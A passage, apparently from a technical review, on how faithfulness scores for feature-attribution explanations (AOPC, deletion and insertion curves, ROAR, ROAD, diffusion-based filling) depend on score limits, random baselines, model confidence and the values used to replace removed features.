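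Interactions also change the best and worst possible scores. In the OR model, removing *a* changes nothing while *b* is present, so even the best order starts with no drop in output. In the AND model, removing either member of a pair eliminates the pair's whole contribution, so removing *a* and then *c* brings the output to 0 in two steps. The worst possible ranking on the AND model scores 0.65, which is higher than the best possible score on the OR model.

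A model that relies on few features is easier to explain with a short list, which could be a reason to keep the raw scores. Edin and colleagues accept that this property can be desirable, but they want researchers to measure it separately, for example by the entropy of the attributions, which shows how evenly importance is spread. This seems right if the score is meant to measure faithfulness. With raw scores, a researcher could improve the score of an already perfect attribution by switching models.

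They also suspect that counting the removals needed to change the prediction has the same weakness. The small models support this, since with a perfect ranking the output falls below 0.5 after one removal in the concentrated model and after two in the spread model.

### Normalised AOPC

The proposed remedy rescales each score so that the lowest possible value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

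normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit).

The equation in the paper mistakenly subtracts the upper limit in the numerator, which would score the best ranking 0 and the worst −1. The paper's algorithm correctly subtracts the lower limit, so the perfect rankings of both linear models score 1. On the spread model, removing the effects in the order 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 gives a raw score of 0.65 and a normalised score of (0.65 − 0.50) / 0.25 = 0.60.

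Finding the limits takes the most computation. The exact version of the method tries every possible order, and 12 words have about 479 million orders. Trying them all is unnecessary because the output depends only on which words are missing. An algorithm can work out the best and worst orders from 2¹² = 4,096 runs of the model, one for each set of missing words. But the number of runs doubles with each extra word and passes a million at 20 words.

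For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which Zhou and Shah had used to produce explanations. One search looks for the order of words with the highest score and another for the one with the lowest. If each search keeps B candidates at every step, a text of N words takes about B × N² runs of the model, whereas an ordinary score takes N. With B = 5, a text of 100 words needs about 50,000 runs, which took around a minute for BERT on one A100 graphics processor. A text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. Researchers can reuse the limits for every attribution method they test on the same model and texts.

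To choose the beam size B, the researchers start at 1 and keep doubling it until two doublings in a row barely change the limits. A beam size of 5 was enough for most datasets, but AG-News, which contains news texts sorted by topic, needed 1,000. Its texts have a median length of 37 words, so a typical one takes about 1.4 million runs. The Yelp and IMDB reviews are longer and needed only 5, so length doesn't seem to be the cause. Edin and colleagues speculate that in AG-News several words have to be removed together before the prediction changes, and that a narrow search discards such combinations too early.

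Beam search can miss the true limits, which makes the estimated range too narrow, and a very good ranking could then score above 1. On texts of up to 12 words, which were short enough for exhaustive search, a beam of 5 led to almost the same rankings of models and methods as exhaustive search did.

### How normalisation changes the rankings

The experiments covered eight attribution methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, and twelve language models, each trained on one of five datasets. The datasets were three sets of reviews (Yelp, IMDB and SST-2), AG-News, and SNLI, where the model judges how two sentences are logically related. The table compares the raw and normalised rankings by their Kendall correlation, which is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

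| Dataset | Ranking of models, comprehensiveness | Ranking of models, sufficiency | Ranking of methods, comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation often changes which model appears to have the more faithful explanations. The correlation of 0.25 on AG-News means that the raw and normalised rankings agree on only about 62% of pairs, though this figure is rough because the paper lists only three models for that dataset. On the three sets of reviews, normalisation mostly preserves the models' order on comprehensiveness, and the large changes are in sufficiency. Some raw comparisons between models are therefore right, but a reader can't tell which ones without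 knowing the limits.

Normalisation mostly preserves the order of the attribution methods within one model, with correlations from 0.81 to 0.99. It can't change the order on a single input, because it only shifts and stretches the scores. The order changes when scores are averaged across inputs, because normalisation gives more weight to inputs with a narrow range. Suppose the possible scores run from 0.2 to 0.3 on one text and from 0.2 to 0.8 on another. Method A scores 0.30 and 0.50, and method B scores 0.20 and 0.68. B has the higher raw average, 0.44 against 0.40, but A has the higher normalised average, 0.75 against 0.40.

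In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin and colleagues identify eleven earlier studies that compare raw scores across models. Some propose a training method or an architecture meant to make a model easier to explain. Others, such as EvalAttAI, compare kinds of models or data. Edin and colleagues don't repeat any of the eleven studies, so their paper casts doubt on the conclusions without refuting them.

*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023), one of the eleven, reports that random rankings on sentences from film reviews had a sufficiency of 0.38 on the ordinary model and 0.30 on the model trained with the new method. A random ranking contains no information about either model, so this gap can't reflect the quality of an explanation.

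Researchers still compare raw scores across models. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, a study of removing attention layers, shares two authors with *Normalized AOPC* but doesn't normalise its scores. For Mistral 7B on SST-2, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.110 on the full model, 0.049 with one layer removed and 0.269 with twelve removed. The paper concludes that removing layers can make explanations less faithful, but acknowledges that a fall in the model's average confidence may be part of the reason. Shifts in the scores' limits could also contribute, which would fit the paper's finding that the explanations' agreement with human markings stayed fairly stable while the faithfulness scores varied widely.

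*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses normalised AOPC as one of four measures for comparing attribution methods on six language models.

### Long texts

The limits also depend on the length of the input. Suppose the four features of the spread model are words in a 40-word text, and the other 36 words don't affect the output. A perfect ranking removes the four relevant words first, and the drop stays at 1.0 for the rest of the test. The score rises from 0.75 to 0.975. For the concentrated model it rises from 0.90 to 0.99, so the gap between the two models shrinks from 0.15 to 0.015. Edin and colleagues suggest that this kind of dilution is why normalisation changed their results less on long texts than on short ones.

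Dilution can also hide serious mistakes. A ranking of the 40-word text that puts four irrelevant words first and the four relevant ones next would score 0.875, higher than a perfect ranking of the four-word text. Normalisation doesn't help much. The lower limit for the long text is 0.05, so the normalised score is (0.875 − 0.05) / (0.975 − 0.05) = 0.89, even though someone who read only the top four words would learn nothing about the prediction.

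*DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that process documents, removes features in chunks of a fixed percentage of the input. Every document then has the same number of steps, so the curves are easy to average, but the dilution remains. With ten chunks, each chunk of the 40-word text contains four words, so a perfect ranking removes all the relevant words at the first step and scores 1.

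Stopping early works better. For long texts, *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) removes only the top 1 to 5% of tokens. On the 40-word text, 5% is two words, so the ranking that begins with four irrelevant words would score 0. For short texts, the same framework removes the top one to five tokens. This is sensible, but scores for long and short texts then measure different things, because 5% of a 1,000-token document is 50 tokens.

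### Random rankings as a control

Running the same test with random rankings is a control that takes much less computation. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) show why this is useful in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, although their study is another of the eleven. They trained BERT on one kind of review and tested its explanations on other kinds. They expected the explanations to be less faithful on unfamiliar reviews, but the scores often went up. The table shows the comprehensiveness of DeepLIFT, a method based on the network's internal activations, for a model trained on Yelp reviews.

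| Test data | DeepLIFT | Random ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| SST | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| IMDB | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Random rankings improve by exactly as much as DeepLIFT does, so the higher scores on SST and IMDB are not evidence that the explanations are better. When a model trained on reviews of musical instruments was tested on reviews of pantry products, random rankings scored 0.27, while attention weights scored only 0.22. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend considering an attribution method for unfamiliar data only if it beats the random ranking.

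In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) applied the control to image classifiers that recognise defect patterns on semiconductor wafers. They used Grad-CAM for three of the networks. For ViT-Tiny, they used attention rollout, which combines the attention weights from all the network's layers. The table gives the deletion areas for 198 wafer maps, and lower areas are better.

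| Network | Heatmap | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.508 |
| ResNet18 with attention modules | 0.486 | 0.498 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.440 | 0.475 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.480 |

DenseNet121's heatmaps did slightly worse than a random order. The areas vary widely between images, so the difference may be chance, but there is no sign that the heatmaps highlighted the pixels that mattered. ResNet18's heatmaps did barely better than random, apparently because they highlighted nearly the same patch in the upper left corner whatever the wafer looked like. Without the random column, a reader might take an area of 0.49 for a mediocre result when it is almost worthless.

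The random scores are all close to 0.5, so ViT-Tiny's low area isn't caused by an output that collapses whichever pixels are removed first. ViT-Tiny isn't inherently easier to explain either, since it scored 0.492 with Grad-CAM, about the same as random, and all four networks scored between 0.091 and 0.130 with RISE. Without a search, the RISE results give a rough idea of the lowest attainable areas. RISE found rankings for DenseNet121 with an average area of 0.130, so the best possible average is at least that low, and Grad-CAM's is far higher.

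Several other recent papers use or recommend this control. Sarpong and Commey describe a faithful attribution as one whose curve rises or falls quickly relative to a random ordering. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) calls the comparison essential for its word-deletion test, partly because the paper also computes its importance scores by deleting words. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026), a study of models that analyse brain recordings, reports AOPC relative to random and finds that one kind of heatmap, averaged over many recordings, scores barely better than random.

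A single random order isn't a reliable control, since in the spread model it could score anywhere from 0.50 to 0.75 by chance. *DocXEval* averages over several random orders. For images, a random order also removes scattered pixels, which damages a picture differently from covering one region. A heatmap from a different image would be a stricter control, since it has the same kind of shape but no information about the image being tested.

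The difference between the areas for the two removal orders needs no such control because it averages zero over random rankings. Hama and colleagues proved this, and *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) notes it for its version of the score. The highest possible difference still depends on the model. A perfect ranking scores 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 on the spread model and 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 on the concentrated one.

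Random rankings also reveal a weakness of normalised AOPC. The next table gives their average comprehensiveness on the four small models.

| Model | Random, raw | Random, normalised | Best raw score minus random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Concentrated | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.275 |
| OR | 0.417 | 0.33 | 0.183 |
| AND | 0.833 | 0.67 | 0.092 |

A normalised score of 0.6 is well above chance on the OR model but below chance on the AND model. Subtracting the random score doesn't make models comparable either, because the largest possible improvement over random varies by a factor of three (last column). Rescaling so that random rankings score 0 and the best ranking scores 1 would correct for both differences.

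Even then, the ranking with the best score may not be the right standard. Exact Shapley values rank a and b ahead of c and d in both the OR and the AND model. This ranking gets a normalised score of 1 on the OR model but 0.73 on the AND model, where the best order starts by removing one member of each pair.

In *Normalized AOPC*, the best attribution method had a comprehensiveness of 0.75 on a BERT model and 0.44 on a RoBERTa model, even after normalisation. Both models were trained on IMDB and tested on Yelp. Edin and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa may fit the assumptions behind attribution methods less well, such as the assumption that features act independently. This is plausible, but random rankings may also have a lower normalised score on the RoBERTa model, which would account for part of the gap.

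### Matching inputs by initial confidence

Scores also depend on how confident the model is before the test begins. If the output starts at 0.2 and never rises, the area under the deletion curve can't be more than 0.2, however bad the ranking. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) reports a strong effect of this kind in a detector of pedestrians in images from moving cars. The study applied a version of RISE to 300 detections from each of two datasets, PIE and JAAD, and divided each set into thirds by the detector's confidence. The deletion areas, where lower is better, were as follows.

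| Confidence | PIE | JAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Middle | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| High | 0.200 | 0.161 |

The area under the degradation curve had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the strength of the detection at the start of the test. The correlation was 0.74 for a very different explanation method that doesn't mask the image. Florez-Zela therefore declines to draw conclusions from the differences between the thirds, although the table, taken at face value, means that explanations are least faithful for the most confident detections.

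The study sorted detections into five bins by initial strength and compared the PIE and JAAD datasets within each bin. PIE had the larger area in the three central bins, by 0.034, 0.043 and 0.048, and the difference was not significant in the two extreme bins. The average gap, weighted by the number of detections in each bin, is about 0.033, compared with 0.048 without binning. Differences in initial strength therefore account for roughly a third of the unbinned gap.

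Dividing each score by the initial output is simpler than matching. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) does this for comprehensiveness, while Chrysostomou and Aletras in effect divide by the drop from the full text to an empty one. But a small divisor magnifies noise. If the initial output is 0.02, a fluctuation of 0.01 changes the result by half. Florez-Zela found the divided score unstable for weak detections, though it confirmed the gap between the datasets in the three central bins.

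Matching and division don't correct for the other causes of different limits. All four small models start at 1.0 and end at 0, so they would fall into the same bin, and dividing by the initial output or the total drop would leave their scores unchanged. The remaining gap between PIE and JAAD could also come from differences in the images. Florez-Zela mentions pedestrian size, lighting and partly hidden figures as possible factors, and reports the gap without concluding that either dataset is better.

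### Which comparisons raw scores permit

Raw scores are suitable for comparing attribution methods when the model, inputs, replacement values, recorded output and stopping point are all the same. Each input then has the same limits for every method. Edin and colleagues make this the only exception to their advice to normalise, and they caution that they haven't tested enough models and tasks to be sure it always holds. When two methods have similar averages, inputs with a wide range of possible scores can determine which method ranks higher.

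Raw scores alone aren't enough to conclude that explanations are more faithful for one model or dataset than for another. Edin and colleagues say this holds even for copies of one architecture trained on the same data from different random starting points. The practical effect varies. Jia and colleagues trained three copies of each network. Deletion areas for copies of the same network differed by at most 0.035, while ViT-Tiny's average was more than 0.2 below that of any other network.

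If computing the limits would take too long, a researcher can at least test random rankings on every model and dataset, which takes little more computation than adding another attribution method to the comparison. If the random scores differ as much as the real ones, as they did for the model trained on Yelp, the difference between the real scores is not evidence about the explanations' faithfulness. If the random scores are equal, the models may still have different upper limits, as the spread and concentrated models did, so a difference between the real scores still doesn't prove that one model's explanations are more faithful.

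## How the replacement for removed features changes the score

The choice of replacement value can determine which attribution method scores best. Removing a feature takes away its information, but it also gives the model an altered input that may be unlike anything in its training data. Either effect can lower the model's output, and the area under the degradation curve combines the two.

### Lost information and unfamiliar images

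Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. Their ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on photographs with the same share of random pixels replaced reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore held enough information to classify most photographs, but the original network couldn't use it. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) also concludes that isolated, unnatural-looking pixels and lost information both contribute to the fall in a pixel-flipping test.

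*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review that compares three attribution methods on two image classifiers, finds that the curve for integrated gradients falls by far the fastest at first and then levels off. The review links this pattern to adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model fail. The early fall reduces the area under the curve, and someone who saw only the area would think the method had chosen the important features.

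In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) measured how far the network's internal representation of the altered image was from that of the nearest training image at each step of the curve. In the insertion test, about 80% of the area accumulates on images far from the training data, because a good ranking raises the output while most of the picture is still missing. In the deletion test, about 80% accumulates on images close to the training data, because the output is high only near the start. They conclude that insertion mainly reflects how a model handles images unlike its training data, and that deletion could be reliable with a good enough replacement.

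Their conclusion about deletion needs some caution, because the part of the curve that contributes most of the area may not be the reason a method scores well. Suppose that blackening any 5% of the pixels confuses a network so badly that its output drops from 1 to 0. All of the area then comes from nearly intact images, but the score is excellent only because the blackened pixels confuse the network.

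Wang and Wang's preference for removing the least relevant features first, which amounts to insertion, is compatible with this conclusion, although it appears to contradict it. Insertion uses stranger images than deletion, but a ranking does well only if the model still recognises the class in them, whereas deletion rewards anything that makes the model fail.

### Eleven replacements on ImageNet

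Picard and colleagues compared eleven replacements:

- a constant colour: zero, a random colour, the average or median colour of the dataset, or the average colour of the image itself
- noise from a uniform or a normal distribution
- the image's own pixels, shuffled across the whole picture or within a small area
- the image with its frequency components scrambled, in either their strength or their alignment

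One study ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using a ResNet50 and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The ranking of the methods changed so much with the replacement for removed features that, according to the study, someone could choose a replacement to favour a particular method. Insertion rankings were much steadier across the eleven replacements, in a comparison that used 14,000 explanations.

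Picard and colleagues don't take the insertion test's steadiness as a sign of quality. Every insertion test starts with a completely emptied image, which is far from the training data whatever fills it. They argue that the test therefore favours the methods that bring the image back towards the training data in the fewest steps, and that these are much the same methods whichever replacement is used. On a vision transformer, with nine replacements and 6,000 explanations, deletion was as unstable as before and insertion was less steady than on the ResNet50.

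A good replacement should remove information and keep the image close to the training data. Picard and colleagues measured the first property by how far the logits fell and the second by the distance to the nearest training image. Existing replacements that did better on one property did worse on the other. Most also weren't neutral, since the ResNet50 often confidently predicted a class for an image made entirely of the replacement.

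They propose computing a replacement image for each network by adjusting an image until the activations just before the network's last layer are close to zero, which leaves the network with almost no evidence for any class. This image removed more information than the usual replacements while staying closer to the training data, and it looked very different across networks. This better balance is useful, but it doesn't establish that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is more accurate.

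### The same instability in a linear model

The best ranking depends on the replacement even in a linear model, which processes unfamiliar inputs exactly as it does normal ones, so unfamiliar images can't be the whole explanation. Such a model multiplies each feature's value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose feature A has a value of 2 and a weight of 1, and feature B has a value of 1 and a weight of 3, so the output is 5. One evaluator sets removed features to zero. Another adds random noise between 0 and 1 to them, which raises each value by 0.5 on average.

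| Order of removal | Outputs with zero | Average outputs with added noise |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 5, 3, 0 | 5, 5.5, 7 |
| B, then A | 5, 2, 0 | 5, 6.5, 7 |

A low deletion area is good, so the evaluator who uses zero prefers B first and the one who adds noise prefers A first.

Picard and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In a linear model, setting a feature to zero lowers the output by the feature's weight times its value. Integrated gradients, occlusion, RISE and gradient times input all rank features by this product, so all four get the best possible deletion area. Adding noise instead changes the output by half the feature's weight on average, so the feature's value no longer matters.

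The paper then concludes that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which both return the weights, are the best methods when the evaluator adds noise. This conclusion has the sign reversed. Noise with a positive average raises the output through every positive weight, so removing the features with the smallest weights first keeps the deletion area low. Removing those with the largest weights first gives the worst area, as in the example. If the noise averaged zero, all orders would give the same area on average. The paper is still right on its main point, that the best order depends on weight times value for one replacement and on the weights alone for the other.

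Neither ranking is wrong, because each replacement defines a different comparison. The size of a house may explain much of the difference in price between it and a studio flat, but none of the difference between it and an equally large house next door. Even if a replacement closely resembled the model's training data, the evaluator would still have to choose which comparison to make.

### Larger patches

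Wang and Wang deleted random patches from photographs and recorded the probability of the predicted class, using six patch sizes from one pixel to 32 by 32 pixels. Smaller patches lowered the probability more for the same share of the image removed. Because the patches were random, they attribute the difference almost entirely to the model's unfamiliarity with the altered images. The retraining result of Hooker and colleagues supports this reading, since removing scattered pixels leaves most of the information in place.

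Larger patches also made the results more similar between two replacements, zero and a blurred copy of the image. Wang and Wang reason that zero removes the content completely but produces strange images, while blurring keeps the image natural but leaves some content behind. If the two give the same result, they argue, neither fault can be affecting it much. This is plausible, but a large blurred square in a sharp photograph is also unusual, so the two replacements could agree partly because both produce strange images.

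With 49 patches per image, whether removed patches were set to zero, set to the average colour or blurred made little difference to the score for most networks. The table shows the area under the curve when the least relevant patches are removed first, minus the area when the most relevant are removed first, so higher scores are better.

| Network and method | Zero | Average colour | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
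| ResNet-18, Grad-CAM | 16.24 | 16.22 | 17.38 |
| ResNet-18, RISE | 14.52 | 14.57 | 16.01 |
| ResNet-18, integrated gradients | 10.28 | 10.51 | 10.04 |
| AlexNet, IBA | 8.13 | 9.20 | 9.20 |
| AlexNet, RISE | 7.43 | 10.65 | 10.65 |

On ResNet-18, all eight existing attribution methods rank in the same order under the three replacements. The leading method also stays the same on five of the six networks. On AlexNet, the exception, RISE rises from fifth place with zero to first with the other two, while IBA drops. The AlexNet scores for the average colour and for blurring are almost identical for nearly every method, which may be a copying error in the paper, but the reversal between zero and the average colour doesn't depend on the blur scores.

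When Wang and Wang removed individual pixels instead of patches, the scores for the plain gradient and integrated gradients changed completely with the replacement, while the scores for Grad-CAM, which produces smooth heatmaps, changed much less. How stable the test looks therefore depends on which attribution methods are compared as well as on the size of the patches.

Møller and colleagues also varied the replacement when they evaluated Ra-NEM, a network they trained to produce heatmaps with a high area. They report the insertion area minus the deletion area for three methods on the ConvNeXt classifier.

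| Replacement | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The methods rank in the same order in every row, but Ra-NEM's lead over RISE is 0.199 when removed features are set to zero and 0.063 when they are blurred. This is a lenient test of whether the ranking depends on the replacement, because the three methods' scores are far apart and Ra-NEM was trained on these same three replacements. The result is consistent with Picard and colleagues' findings, since a new replacement can change the order of fifteen similar methods without changing the order of three very different ones.

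### Subtracting one area from the other

The simplest way to handle the effect of the replacement is to change the score and leave the images as they are. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff found that the ranking of six attribution methods varied with the replacement, and in 2024 they proposed the symmetric relevance gain. This score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, with the same replacement in both tests. Wang and Wang's table uses the same score on a different scale.

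The subtraction removes any damage that doesn't depend on the ranking. If blackening half of an image lowers the output by 0.3 whichever half it is, both curves are 0.3 lower at that point and the difference between them is unaffected. Often, though, the damage varies with the ranking. Following a noisy heatmap removes thousands of scattered pixels, while following a smooth one removes a single region, and one may affect the network's output far more than the other.

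Blücher and colleagues found that the symmetric gain made rankings more consistent. Picard and colleagues repeated the test with 12 attribution methods and 10 replacements, and found it as unstable as the separate areas. They suggest that the earlier results looked stable because none of the replacements removed much information. The symmetric gain is still a better default than either area alone, since it requires no further tests once an evaluator has run both, but the choice of replacement still matters.

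### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues went further with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They compute an attribution for every training and test image and replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of pixels with the average colour. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A good attribution should make this accuracy fall steeply. Because the new network is trained on images with the same kind of grey gaps, the altered test images now resemble its training data.

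"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" tested 18 attribution methods on three collections of photographs by removing the pixels each method ranked highest and retraining the network. The tests used five networks for each combination of method, collection and level of removal, more than 1,300 in all. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient) did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal. So did SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions of several noisy copies of an image. Only two variants clearly beat random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the attributions before averaging them, and VarGrad, which uses their variance. Without retraining, the first three methods had appeared to work.

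The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one that produced the explanations. Hooker and colleagues concede this but argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the missing pixels were very likely informative to the original model as well. They acknowledge that accuracy may not fall if the same information is still available elsewhere in the image. Wang and Wang object that the method explains the dataset and the type of network more than the particular network of interest.

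Hooker and colleagues use an example in ROAR's favour that illustrates the objection. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed features in what they regard as the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. The original model's accuracy fell quickly, but a retrained model's accuracy held steady until the removal reached the informative features. They conclude that removal without retraining wrongly rewards a useless ranking.

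All 16 features in this dataset contain strong noise from a common source. A model fitted to all of them uses the 12 uninformative features to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. When the 12 are removed, its accuracy falls because it can no longer cancel the noise. A new model trained without them can cancel the noise by comparing the four informative features with one another. ROAR is therefore right that the data can be predicted without the 12 features, but ordinary removal is right that the original model depends on them, which is the relevant result for someone who wants to know what a deployed model relies on.

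### Filling gaps from the surrounding pixels

Retraining also creates a problem, because the pattern of removed features can reveal the answer. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution marks the object, and removing the marked pixels leaves a grey hole on the same side. A retrained network can use the position of the hole to classify the picture correctly, so its accuracy stays high and the attribution gets a bad score.

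Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this happens with real attributions. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but gave it only the black-and-white masks that showed which pixels the evaluator would remove. It reached nearly 80% accuracy with the masks from one attribution method, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full photographs. They describe the leak with an identity from information theory:

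information about the class in the altered image = information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known + information in the mask − what the mask would add for someone who already has the altered image.

An evaluator wants to measure only the first term on the right. If a constant replaces the removed features, the altered image reveals the mask, so the last term is close to zero and the mask's information counts in full.

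Rong and colleagues fill in removed pixels in a way that is hard to spot. They replace each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four that share a side with it each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones each have a weight of 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, they solve the equations for all of them together. They then add a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their regularity. They call the test with this filling and no retraining ROAD, for "remove and debias". They used rank correlations to compare the rankings of eight attribution methods under different versions of the test.

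| Rankings compared | Constant filling | Filling from neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Most- and least-relevant-first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most- and least-relevant-first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining hardly changes the ranking once the gaps are filled this way, so they recommend skipping it. This cuts the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

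The higher agreement improves on correlations near zero, but it is indirect evidence of accuracy. The eight methods were integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and three variants of each. Wang and Wang criticise validating a metric by how consistently it ranks a few chosen methods. The two removal orders also don't have to agree, since interactions between features can give them different best rankings. Rong and colleagues themselves note that perfect agreement might not be desirable.

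ROAD also counts a pixel as important only if its content can't be inferred from its neighbours. If an attribution picks out scattered pixels, the filling restores most of their content and the model's output barely changes, even if the model relies heavily on them. This may be one reason for the bias towards blurry heatmaps that *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports for both ROAR and ROAD.

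### Keeping the top features and fine-tuning

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why respected methods did worse than random under ROAR. Removing the highest-scoring pixels first leaves those with large negative scores until last. These often lie on the object, so a retrained network still recognises it from the pixels that remain. A pixel can raise the logit of the predicted class and still get a negative score for that class's probability if it raises the logits of other classes more.

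One fix is to remove features by the size of their scores, regardless of sign. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked features, remove the rest, and measure how well a model can still classify the images. They also replace full retraining with fine-tuning, which trains the original model a little further on the altered images. The version that needs the least computation changes only the last layer, so most of the original model stays intact. Fine-tuning with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds takes about a hundredth of the computation of full retraining.

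The paper's final score is the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the top-ranked features and one for removing the features with the largest absolute attribution scores. A higher score is better. The paper reports results for two ImageNet classifiers.

| Method | ResNet50 | Swin transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
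| Integrated gradients with added noise | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Cai and colleagues regard the test as sound partly because integrated gradients did best on three smaller datasets, as they expected from theory. That argument is somewhat circular if the purpose of the test is to find out which methods work. Their setup also helps integrated gradients, because the evaluator fills removed pixels with the same reference value that the method uses to compute its scores. They argue that an explanation relative to one reference should be tested with the same reference. This is fair for judging one method on its own terms, but it favours that method over others that use no reference. The collapse of integrated gradients on the Swin transformer at least indicates that the test doesn't automatically favour it.

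The shape of the mask could still leak the class. High accuracy is the goal here, so a leak would make an attribution look better than it is, whereas under ROAR a leak makes a good attribution look bad. Changing only the last layer should limit the leak, since the rest of the network can't learn to extract information from masks.

### Filling gaps with generated images

The most elaborate replacement method uses a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a realistic image over many small steps. FUD, introduced in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), keeps the top-ranked pixels, fills the rest with noise and lets the diffusion model complete the picture, restoring the kept pixels after every step. Over the last 5% of the steps, it also uses the gradient of the classifier under evaluation to push the new content away from the predicted class,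 because the diffusion model might otherwise add evidence for that class. The score tracks the classifier's confidence as FUD replaces more of the least relevant pixels.

Zhu and colleagues used an out-of-distribution detector to check whether the altered images look normal to the classifier. The table gives the detector's AUROC, where 0.5 means that the detector can't tell altered images from ordinary photographs.

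| Test | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary insertion and deletion | 0.897 | 0.878 |
| ROAD | 0.712 | 0.758 |
| FUD | 0.686 | 0.645 |

FUD's images are the hardest to detect, though ROAD comes close on ResNet-50 with a far simpler filling method. FUD takes about four seconds per image with 100 diffusion steps.

The new filling reorders the attribution methods considerably. Of the eleven that Zhu and colleagues tested, ISA had the best ordinary insertion area, 0.568, but came tenth on FUD. Integrated gradients moved from seventh to third. Without knowing what the classifier relied on, we can't tell which order is closer to the truth. Zhu and colleagues also cite the smoother curves as evidence for their method. With the new filling, ResNet-50's confidence falls much more steadily under integrated gradients, with a Kendall correlation of 0.69 instead of 0.22. But removing evidence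 against a class should raise the confidence, so a faithful ranking won't always produce a steady fall.

Realistic fillings can also put back what the evaluator meant to remove. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful attribution marks the snow, the evaluator removes it, and an image generator fills the gap with more snow to match the surroundings. FUD steers the filling away from the predicted class, which should counteract this. But Zhu and colleagues report that with half or more of the pixels kept, the completed images are almost indistinguishable from the originals, so the test may be removing very little over that part of the curve.

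The push against the class has a drawback, because following a classifier's gradient to lower its confidence is also how researchers make adversarial examples. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this danger for images that keep only the unimportant pixels, which is why FUD has no counterpart to the test that deletes the most relevant pixels first. When the least relevant pixels are deleted first, confidence can fall because of the missing pixels, the content that the diffusion model invented, or the push against the class.

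## Whether the score agrees with other evidence

Researchers can't check an area score directly because the true importance of each feature is usually unknown. Some have borrowed ideas from psychological testing, which faces the same problem. A score is valid if it measures the intended property, and reliable if it gives consistent results. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that a score must be reliable to be valid, but that reliability doesn't guarantee validity. Reliability is much easier to test than validity.

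### From one image to the next

Tomsett and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and computed AOPC on all 10,000 test images, removing 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each. They compared four attribution methods and an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in an image without consulting the network. For each image they ranked the methods by score, and then measured how well the rankings of different images agreed, using a statistic called Krippendorff's α:

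α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

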